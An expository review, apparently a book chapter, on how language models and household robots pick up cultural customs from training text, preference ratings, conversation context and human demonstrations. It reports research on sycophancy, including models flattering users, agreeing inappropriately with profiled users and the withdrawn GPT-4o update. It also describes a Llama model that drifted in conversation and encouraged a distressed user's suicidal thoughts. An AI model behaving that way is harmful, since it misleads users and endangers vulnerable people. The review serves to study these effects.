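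The same researchers also asked the model which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and a beard. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo washes hair. The model chose most like people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the survey data, however, it was unlike any country on two of the main statistical dimensions.

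*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023, later updated to include GPT-4o) placed five GPT models on a standard map of countries' values, using the ten questions that determine each country's position. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of foreigners and different sexual orientations. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they differed in how secular they were. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, was much more secular than GPT-3, and Tao and colleagues suspect that the raters' own culture contributed to this.

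They then told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought its answers closer to those of 71% of countries. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. A robot told that its family is Finnish might therefore behave less like a Finn than one told nothing.

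### Whether the language of the request matters

If a model learned about each culture mainly from text in that culture's language, a family might get local manners by speaking its own language at home. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found some support for this. GPT's answers were more "interdependent" (focused on people as parts of a group) and more "holistic" (focused on context and relationships) in Chinese than in English. MIT Sloan reports that ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, shifted in the same way.

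Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, repeated Lu and colleagues' tests on eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They used 30 to 60 questions in each main experiment, compared with 4 to 12 in the original study. Language affected a few models on a few tasks, but not in a consistent pattern. Sun and Wang conclude that the original result came from the particular models and questions used. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined their critique.

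Sun and Wang's replication has its own weaknesses. They didn't have the original questions, so they wrote new ones, and they made the models justify every answer, which could change the answers. In one experiment they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. If the models followed that instruction, the language could make little difference. The results show that the effect is unreliable, but they don't rule it out.

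A later test supports that reading. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports that models put an average of 10.7 objects into a landscape when prompted in Chinese and 8.9 when prompted in English. Psychologists would expect this difference if Chinese prompts elicited more holistic thinking. The models also explained behaviour in terms of groups slightly more often when prompted in Chinese. The expected difference didn't appear on another task.

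*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with survey data, and found no consistent relationship between how well a model handled a language and how closely it matched the opinions of that language's speakers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgements varied with the language but remained closest to those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries.

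Household robots also work with images. In *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions were holistic for 73% of pictures from Japanese cultural collections, 47 percentage points more than for a general set of photographs. But grammar may account for part of what looks like cultural style, because translating captions between English and Japanese changed the balance of holistic and analytic descriptions by about 13% on average.

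Image generators seem to have defaults that are hard to shift. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested six and found that all of them favoured low "power distance", meaning little deference to authority, in both English and Chinese. Changing the country in the prompt from the United States to China raised the power-distance score by about 0.3, while changing the language moved no score by more than 0.09 on average. This could matter for a robot like NEO, whose world model generates a video of a task before the robot moves. A video model with similar defaults might show a child and a grandmother being served in the order they sat, even in a family that always serves the grandmother first.

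### When the order of the options matters more than the country

The most serious objection to all these questionnaires is that a model's answers depend too much on how the researcher asks. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, so that "very important" came last, for example, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on the 0-to-1 scale.

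Khan and colleagues also asked the models to rate job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example in how individualistic they sounded. Several of the apparent preferences changed when the models were asked to give reasons before rating. In another experiment, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others, as earlier researchers had reported. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time.

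Telling models to answer as people from a given country also worked badly. On average, the gap between the models' answers and those of the people they were imitating was 6.14 times the gap between the answers of people in different countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times, so on these questions the models were still, on average, a worse guide to a country's opinions than people from another country.

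The surveys may still be useful evidence. Khan and colleagues note that human answers also change with the design of a rating scale, and they accept that a model's cultural leanings may be stable in some narrow circumstances. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings and found no systematic effect from any of them, although they varied only the description of the respondent.

If reversing the options in the worked example moves each of the model's three answers by 0.15 towards country B, the distance to A becomes 0.09 and the distance to B becomes 0.73, so the model is still much nearer to A. Shifts of this size could easily change whether GPT-4o seems closer to Finland or to the Netherlands, but they are less likely to explain why Jordan's measured distance is twenty times Finland's.

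Even a reliable survey of a model's opinions would reveal little about how it would behave in a hallway or at a table. A model might endorse respect for authority and still not let a professor take the better chair. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that survey answers predict what models do in everyday use.

### Taarof, or refusing the coffee

Taarof is the Persian etiquette of ritual offers and refusals. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver in Iran may tell a passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying.

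Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built a test from 450 scenes of this kind. Each specifies the place, the roles of the user and the model, some background, the user's opening line and the response that Persian custom calls for. The researchers took the expected responses from academic and cultural references, and native speakers reviewed them. About 70% of the scenes call for taarof. For example, an employee should decline at first when her boss gets up for coffee and offers her some. In the other scenes, taarof would be wrong. If an employee has brought everyone a traditional drink from his own culture, the chief executive should try it, since declining could seem disrespectful.

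The researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether each response met the expectation, and its judgements matched human ones in 94% of a sample of 50. They also tested three groups of 11 people, including heritage speakers, who have a family connection to Persian.

| Respondents | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
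| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models, in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who had never learned taarof. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the answers from Llama 3, an open model from Meta, as polite, but where taarof was expected, only 41.7% of the model's answers followed it. The model typically accepted an offer at once and said thank you, which is good manners in much of the English-speaking world.

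Switching to Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score on the taarof scenes from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's by 33 points. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English scenes hardly affected the larger models. The language effect was much stronger than Sun and Wang found with questionnaires, probably because taarof consists largely of things people say, mostly in Persian. A Persian request makes those lines more probable, whereas people express opinions about authority in every language. Switching languages might help less with customs that involve few words, such as where to leave one's shoes.

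Some correct answers came with the wrong reasons. In one scene, a woman offers to pay a restaurant bill and the model's character should insist on paying. GPT-4o did insist, but explained that men customarily pay. Taarof would also require insisting if a man had offered. GPT-4o scored 43.6% when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, so part of its apparent knowledge of taarof came from a gender stereotype.

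The researchers then tried to teach the custom to Llama 3. Putting 12 examples in the context raised its score on scenes that called for taarof from 37.2% to 57.6%, which suggests that the model already had some relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning on model answers raised the score to 59.0%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' result. The model also improved on scenes where taarof was out of place.

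That result is probably somewhat inflated. The training and test scenes came from the same collection, and GPT-4 both wrote some of the training answers and judged the results. Each test ended after one reply, while real taarof can go several rounds. All five models date from 2024, and their successors may do better without special training.

A household robot would often act as host. It should offer an Iranian guest tea again after he refuses, and perhaps a third time. Elsewhere this would be pestering. When a host in one scene kept offering a piece of chocolate after being refused, a non-Iranian participant responded, "Excuse me? I said no!" If a robot followed one rule for all guests, some wouldn't get the tea they wanted and others would be annoyed.

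### Why models write "nuanced"

Researchers can use preference training to teach a model a custom deliberately, as they did with taarof. The training can also produce habits nobody asked for, such as the frequent use of "delve", which podcast speakers seem to have picked up from ChatGPT.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of these words by comparing a small Llama 3.2 model before and after post-training. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts published in 2020, before chatbots were common, and had them continue the text. Per million words, the base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times and "underscore" 4.3 times, while the post-trained model used them 51.4 and 124.9 times. The lowest figures reflect only one or two occurrences, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the direction is clear. Of the 814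 words that the post-trained model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the scientists' original second halves.

Juzek and Ward suspected that human raters slightly prefer texts containing such words. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants chose between two versions of an abstract, similar in length and content, one with more of the suspect words than the other. The researchers left out "delve" and other well-known examples because many readers now recognise and dislike them. After the researchers excluded careless participants, the rest chose the version with more suspect words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

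Training can amplify a preference this small. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and raters prefer the first by odds of *o* to 1. In theory, direct preference optimisation makes the first answer *o*^(1/β) times as likely as the second, where β controls how closely the model is kept to its starting point. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 are about 1.10 to 1, so the preferred answer becomes 2.6 times as likely as the other with β at 0.1, a common choice, and 6.8 times as likely with β at 0.05. Real training only approximates this theoretical result. Meta used the method for Llama 3.

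The evidence that raters have the preference is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made many of them. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and texts, but it compares the average, 0.524, with zero, when chance would be 0.5. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, which puts 0.524 only one and a half standard errors above chance. Participants also chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase.

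If raters do like these words, it is unclear whose taste that reflects. The words could come from the raters' own dialects of English, although Juzek and Ward note that nobody has confirmed this. The preference could also reflect the raters' age, since they tend to be young and almost all of the overused words were becoming more common before chatbots existed. Or people judging unfamiliar text quickly may treat an impressive word as a sign of quality. In that case, the preference for "nuanced" would come from the rating task, and the raters might never use the word at home.

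### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. The increase continued with later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the company's own training.

ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for suitable style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, the reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same tasks without those words.

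OpenAI had given the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the context, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The company thinks later training made this worse, because some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, were reused as training examples. It withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also overused goblins. OpenAI eventually added an instruction to its coding assistant not to mention the creatures.

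This is a company's account of its own systems, and outsiders don't have the data to check it. But it explains why the goblins clustered in one personality, which a general fashion for goblins among internet users would not. People invented goblins, but no community has a custom of mentioning them in software advice. A robot maker that sold a choice of personalities could have the same problem. If it rewarded bowing when training a "formal butler" personality, robots in homes that chose other personalities might start to bow too.

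### A love of cats in a list of numbers

A habit can also pass from one model to another through text that has no visible connection to the habit. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the method and test how far the effect extends.

The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before. One proposed explanation is that the teacher's instruction slightly changes which digits it chooses, and that the weight changes that make the student match those digits also happen to make "cat" more likely.

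Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on LoRA, a shortcut that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. When they trained all the weights in the ordinary way, the effect disappeared. A table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables to it, and if their width, or "rank", is 8, training sets only 16,000 numbers. A love of cats passed on best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, but a love of dolphins never passed on.

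The effect also depended on context. An open model called Qwen normally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in up to 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standing instruction as the training, but in only about 13% without that instruction.

These results make it unlikely that tastes spread invisibly whenever one model learns from another's output. They don't fully explain the original findings, because Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is also a cheap way to customize a model, so a company might well use it to give each household its own version.

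### Telling an inherited custom from a trained one

A robot's owner can't tell from its behaviour alone where a habit came from. Researchers can narrow down the source by checking whether the base model already has the habit and whether any group of people does. A model that accepts an offer of coffee straight away behaves like the non-Iranians in the taarof study, and has probably reproduced a custom of the people who wrote most of its English training text. The word "nuanced" was rare in both the base model's output and the scientists' own abstracts, which suggests that the model's habit of using it came from post-training. Researchers could identify the source of the goblin references only from OpenAI's records of its rewards.

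Some behaviour may come from a mixture of groups and match none of them. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' descriptions of different countries' values were very similar to each other, near the middle of almost every scale, and far from the countries' real values. A robot in Cairo that relied on such a description could follow customs that are neither Egyptian nor American, and a family might find them harder to identify than a foreign guest's.

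The source of a habit also affects what a manufacturer can do about it. If a model lacks taarof because its English training text contains little of it, Persian prompts or a dozen good examples can help. More Persian text wouldn't remove the goblins, because the company's reward would keep producing them. If the raters' taste is the cause, the company has to decide whose taste should replace it, and the families who buy the robot would probably like to make that choice themselves.

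## Whether conversation and feedback change a language model

A family that dislikes its robot's manners can influence the language model in two ways. It can talk to the robot, which changes the model's context. That effect lasts as long as the conversation or, if the software saves a profile of the user, as long as the profile. The family can also rate the robot's answers, for example with a thumbs-up button. The company can then combine those ratings with other customers' and train new weights on them, which changes the model for everyone. Researchers have measured both effects in chatbots and found that the model often adapts to the person using it, but it is less clear that it adapts to the customs of that person's family.

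### Matching a user's words and grammar

People who talk to each other tend to pick up each other's way of speaking, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this convergence. For example, if a guest keeps calling the settee a couch, the host may soon call it a couch too.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked for convergence in real conversations between ChatGPT and its users in eight languages. The measure compares how often B uses a word just after A has used it with how often B uses it in general:

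Convergence of B to A = P(B uses the word, given that A just did) − P(B uses the word)

If a robot says "couch" in 10% of all its replies, but in 54% of its replies to messages containing "couch", it scores 0.44. A score of zero means that the other speaker's word choice made no difference. Blevins calculated this score for common nouns and for function words, such as "the", "of" and "not", and made the same measurements on two collections of English conversations between people.

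| Who adapts to whom | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People to each other, everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| People asking for technical help, to their helpers | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| The helpers, to the people asking | 0.103 | 0.020 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other. ChatGPT adapted to its users two to three times as much as they adapted to it, and it adapted more than they did in all eight languages.

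Part of the difference probably comes from the length of ChatGPT's answers. An exchange in the English ChatGPT data averages roughly 430 words and word pieces, compared with 30 to 40 in the human conversations, and a long answer has more chances to repeat a noun. Subtracting the general rate only partly corrects for this. An assistant also has to mention couches when somebody asks about couches, although the human helpers had a similar job and scored far lower.

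An earlier experiment avoids some of these problems. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models take over one speaker's part in collections of everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, then compared each reply with the human one it replaced. The models matched the length of the other speaker's last message more closely than the human had in 62.5% of the pairings of a model with a collection, and reused more of its words in 79.2%. Models with only pretraining generally matched the other speaker more closely than post-trained ones, which were often nearer the human level. This suggests that much of the matching comes from learning to continue a text in the same style.

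Language models also converge in grammar when they talk to each other. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different ways of speaking and had them chat in pairs about what makes a good day. The researchers took grammatical patterns that one copy used in the second half of a chat and checked whether its partner had used them in the first half. They made the same check against a speaker from an unrelated chat. The odds of a match were about 22% higher for the real partner. In 650 telephone conversations between people, the odds were about 26% higher.

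That similarity may not come from the same process in people and models. Kandra and colleagues suggest that the model adapts because its context contains the whole conversation word for word, which is more than any person could remember. If so, the adaptation should disappear when the software clears the context, while a host may keep saying "couch" for a week after the guest leaves.

All of this concerns text, but a household robot would talk. People may adapt less to a voice they believe is artificial. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) cites a spoken experiment in which people copied their partner's sentence structure less when they thought the partner was an AI, although the partner was the same person throughout.

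### Dialect, politeness and private names

A model that repeats its user's nouns doesn't necessarily adopt the user's way of speaking. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) followed an open model, OLMo 2, through the stages of its training. The model's score for reproducing a user's British spelling fell from 0.171 after pretraining to 0.058 after training on preferences, and its score for informal language fell from 0.413 to 0.009. It continued to answer formal messages formally. Such a model would reply to a grandfather's full sentences with full sentences, and to his granddaughter's slang in standard English.

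Five commercial chatbots matched some varieties of English more often than others. They reproduced British spelling at rates of 0.089 to 0.207 and Nigerian Pidgin at 0.116 to 0.502, but African American English at 0.009 at most. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar bias in six open models, which favoured Standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. This heavy dependence on the user's variety suggests that matching is not a general courtesy towards users. A household robot with this bias would sound formal and out of place to a family whose dialect is part of its life together.

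There is less evidence about politeness. Kumar (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, collected 22,500 prompts and responses at five levels of politeness and found that polite prompts improved the average quality of answers by up to 11%, though not in every language or model. The study did not measure whether the models were polite in return. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that giving models a memory will help them adapt to a particular user's norms, but reports little evidence of this so far.

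People also make agreements about words that hold only with a particular partner. Psychologists call these conceptual pacts, which *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes as temporary and flexible. Two sisters may call the cupboard under the stairs "the dungeon". If one of them suddenly calls it "the cupboard", the other may hesitate, though she wouldn't if a stranger did. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded in games of describing and identifying things without forming such pacts. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that models, like people, can learn to form conventions, but that the two don't form them with each other.

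A pact like the sisters' is a small convention in Lewis's sense. It becomes a household custom only when others keep it up and pass it on. A robot that had merely picked up "the dungeon" from its context might use the name with a plumber who didn't know what it meant.

### Drifting away from the assistant

A long conversation can also change which character the model simulates. *The Assistant Axis* tested three open models in conversations of up to 15 exchanges, with other models playing the users, and found that all three drifted when the talk was about feelings or about AI itself.

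In one of these conversations, a Llama model talking to a simulated user in distress ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. In a separate test, one of the models was more likely to answer a harmful request just after playing a character far from the assistant (a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5). The model also gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, though the two characters were about equally far from the assistant.

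The measurements suggest that drift is more temporary than an upbringing, in which changes would build up from one evening's talk to the next. The content of a user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell along the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mainly on what the user had just said. A widower who talks to his robot about his wife until midnight might bring out an unusual character, then bring back the usual one by asking for a recipe. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, because it affects what people say next.

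Engineers can also limit drift directly. When the researchers kept the models' activity from falling below the assistant's typical level on the axis, harmful answers to prompts meant to bring out bad characters fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. This would help keep a robot safe, but wouldn't help it learn a family's customs. The drift in these conversations also didn't move the models towards any of the user's customs.

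### What a stored profile does

Saved notes about a user could help a robot learn how a family lives, but they can also encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when a different response would be better.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and condensed each student's conversations into a profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts about matters such as food, travel and traditions. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person was in the wrong.

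| Model | No context | Change with the full conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the full conversations or the profiles. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profiles. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have had more influence than anything the students had said.

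This study comes closest of these to testing customs, because the forum's verdict represents a group's view of acceptable behaviour. Three of the five models sided with the user against the group more often when given the user's profile. But forum readers aren't the user's family, and some families would have taken the user's side.

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted a model's agreement with a user only when it was inappropriate. They excluded agreement with true claims and genuine preferences, which earlier measurements had often failed to distinguish from inappropriate agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement from a model, each for a particular invented user, and sent them to 14 models.

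Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different invented user made little difference, so the increase depended on whose profile it was. The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

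Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% for the most open-minded users. In a household, the person who takes correction worst might therefore be corrected the least. These figures show how sensitive the models are to messages written to test them, but they are little guide to how often this would happen in ordinary household conversation.

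### How ratings can teach a model to agree

Researchers knew about sycophancy before chatbots had much memory. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Ethan Perez and colleagues documented it in 2022 and observed that it tended to increase with model size. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then found it in five assistants. They also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for whether the answer was true. Human ratings therefore became a leading suspected cause of sycophancy.

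The usual training procedure begins with a person choosing the better of two answers to the same message. The company collects many such choices and fits a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, *r*. Most companies assume that the scores relate to people's choices by the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should prefer each one half the time. If they prefer answer A 60% of the time, its score has to be higher than the other answer's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

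Suppose a man tells his robot that cast-iron pans are safe in the dishwasher. Answer A agrees with him, and answer B explains that the pan will rust. If 60% of raters choose A, because it sounds friendlier or because they believe the same thing, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, since it has no separate information about rust. If the chatbot originally agreed 20% of the time and the penalty (β in the earlier calculation about "nuanced") is 0.2, training in theory multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, so the chatbot then agrees about 65% of the time. If 60% of raters had chosen B instead, the same training would have reduced agreement to about 3%.

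Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings makes a model more agreeable. If training is light and the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreement increases when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one is above zero. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is so flattering that almost everyone rejects it. They then win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because the strong rejection in one pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine. Training would therefore make the model slightly less agreeable.

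Their analysis also implies that training hardly shifts a model that is already sure of its answer, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. This partly protects the model's factual answers about rust. A model can seldom be so sure whether a particular family minds people eating in the living room, so its answers about customs may be easier to change.

To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. As they generated more answers to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The reward models favoured correction on most questions, so human feedback doesn't always teach a model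 to agree.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't shown, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. Household feedback would work this way, since the owner with the cast-iron pan would also be the one rating the answer. Hiring independent raters might help, although *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that people working under the same conditions can share a bias that checking their agreement won't reveal.

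### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

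OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, which are part of the context, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version's weights, which took about a day. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much attention to short-term feedback.

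This is the best documented case of ratings from ordinary users contributing to a change in a model's manner. How much the ratings contributed is unclear, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also wrote that memory had made the problem worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. The users' approval is perhaps the most useful detail for a robot maker, because people who tried an agreeable robot for a week might rate it highly and still not want to live with it.

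### What newer measurements show

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how far each answer agreed with the user in three public collections of human choices between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right.

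The collections differed most on invalid claims about morals or relationships, a subject close to household customs. When a user made such a claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Human feedback could therefore give a company's model quite different manners, depending on whom the company asked and how it worded the question.

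Companies also use language models as raters, with written marking guides. The Meta researchers picked 20 desirable-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and had a model write guides for them. The guide for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. After training on such guides, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of the test messages, compared with 36.9% after training on guides for the opposite values. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and values chosen at random had no consistent effect. Still, a maker of household robots might write a similar value into its guide, such as "keep the peace at home".

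### When a family's custom and one member's wish conflict

Suppose a family doesn't start dinner until everyone is at the table. The father, who uses the robot more than anyone else, comes home hungry while the grandmother is still upstairs. He asks for his plate and says waiting is silly. A robot that kept the custom would probably offer to call her, but it would bring him something to eat at once if he were diabetic and had low blood sugar.

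If nothing in the robot's context mentions the custom, the robot would most likely serve the father, because it has only his request to act on. It might also copy his word for the meal, but that wouldn't affect when the family eats. A stored profile of him would make the robot more likely to agree that waiting is silly. The context can also hold customs, and a saved note that the family waits for the grandmother would make the robot more likely to wait. The studies of profiles don't show whether the profile or the note would have more influence, since they never tested one person's profile against a rule shared by several people.

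Feedback has a different problem because some people rate more often than others. Suppose the father gives one point for being served early and rates the robot six times in ten. The other three would each take a point away, but they weren't talking to the robot, and each rates it only one time in ten. The average total is 0.6 − 0.3, or +0.3, in favour of serving him early. If all four always rated it, the total would be 1 − 3, or −2. A company that trained on such uneven ratings from many homes would teach its robots to serve whoever asks, including in homes where nobody had ever complained about waiting.

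Serving the father isn't necessarily a fault. He lives there, the food is his too, and the household would soon return a robot that refused on principle to serve him dinner. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would count respect for a genuine preference as appropriate. Telling him that the custom is silly is different, because three other people disagree and the robot's only reason to take his side is that he is the one talking.

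Pleasing people and keeping their customs often lead to the same behaviour. If everyone at the table frowned when the robot served too early, it could learn to wait by trying to please them, and children probably learn some customs by wanting approval in a similar way. But a child reaching for the potatoes may imagine what her grandmother would say even when her grandmother is upstairs. A robot responding only to the father's request and profile has nothing in its context about the grandmother.

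To test whether a robot keeps the custom or aims to please, researchers could have different people make the same request in the same household. The father, the daughter and a visiting friend would each ask for an early plate on different evenings, with their own profiles in the robot's context. The robot should give all three much the same answer if it keeps the custom, but if it aims to please, it should give in most readily to the person with the fullest profile or the one who takes refusal worst.

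## What robots learn from human demonstrations and from a particular home

If a family waits for the grandmother before eating, their robot has to leave the plates on the counter until she arrives. Its language model may plan for it to wait, but its action model controls the hands, and that model learned what to do with plates from recordings of people. The recordings show customs along with chores, because anyone who sets a table does it in a particular way.

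### Copying what the demonstrator did

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict a demonstrator's actions from camera images, using recorded pairs of the two. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) traces the method to work by Pomerleau in 1989. It also describes a later drone that learned to fly down a forest trail from a hiker's camera footage, with each image labelled with the direction the hiker walked.

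Write π(a | o, l) for the probability that the model gives to an action *a* when the cameras show *o* and the instruction is *l*. Training looks for the weights that make this sum as large as possible over all the recorded moments, where *a* is what the demonstrator did:

Σ log π(a | o, l)

In current systems, the action *a* is usually a short run of movements. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, so that it is minimised. No term in the sum represents the purpose of an action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that behaviour cloning learns which action goes with which situation without modelling the reward, which is what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

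Suppose an operator puts away 100 mugs and, for no reason, taps 90 of them on the shelf before letting go. If the model taps with probability *q*, these choices contribute 90 log *q* + 10 log(1 − *q*) to the sum of log probabilities. That is largest when 90/*q* = 10/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.9, and the best-fitting model taps nine mugs in ten. The same arithmetic gives a probability near 1 to opening the fingers, which every mug requires. The result resembles over-imitation in children, but it doesn't require the model to have any belief about how mugs work.

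Robots pick up habits from human demonstrations. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes a parcel-sorting robot that pats down plastic packaging before scanning it, which flattens the label so that the scanner can read it. Nobody programmed the pat; the robot learned it from its demonstrators. It would have learned the pat just as well if patting had served no purpose.

One operator's quirks matter less when many operators supply the recordings. If only one operator in twenty taps mugs, the model taps about one mug in twenty. The model still picks up habits that nearly all the operators share, and those are more likely to be customs.

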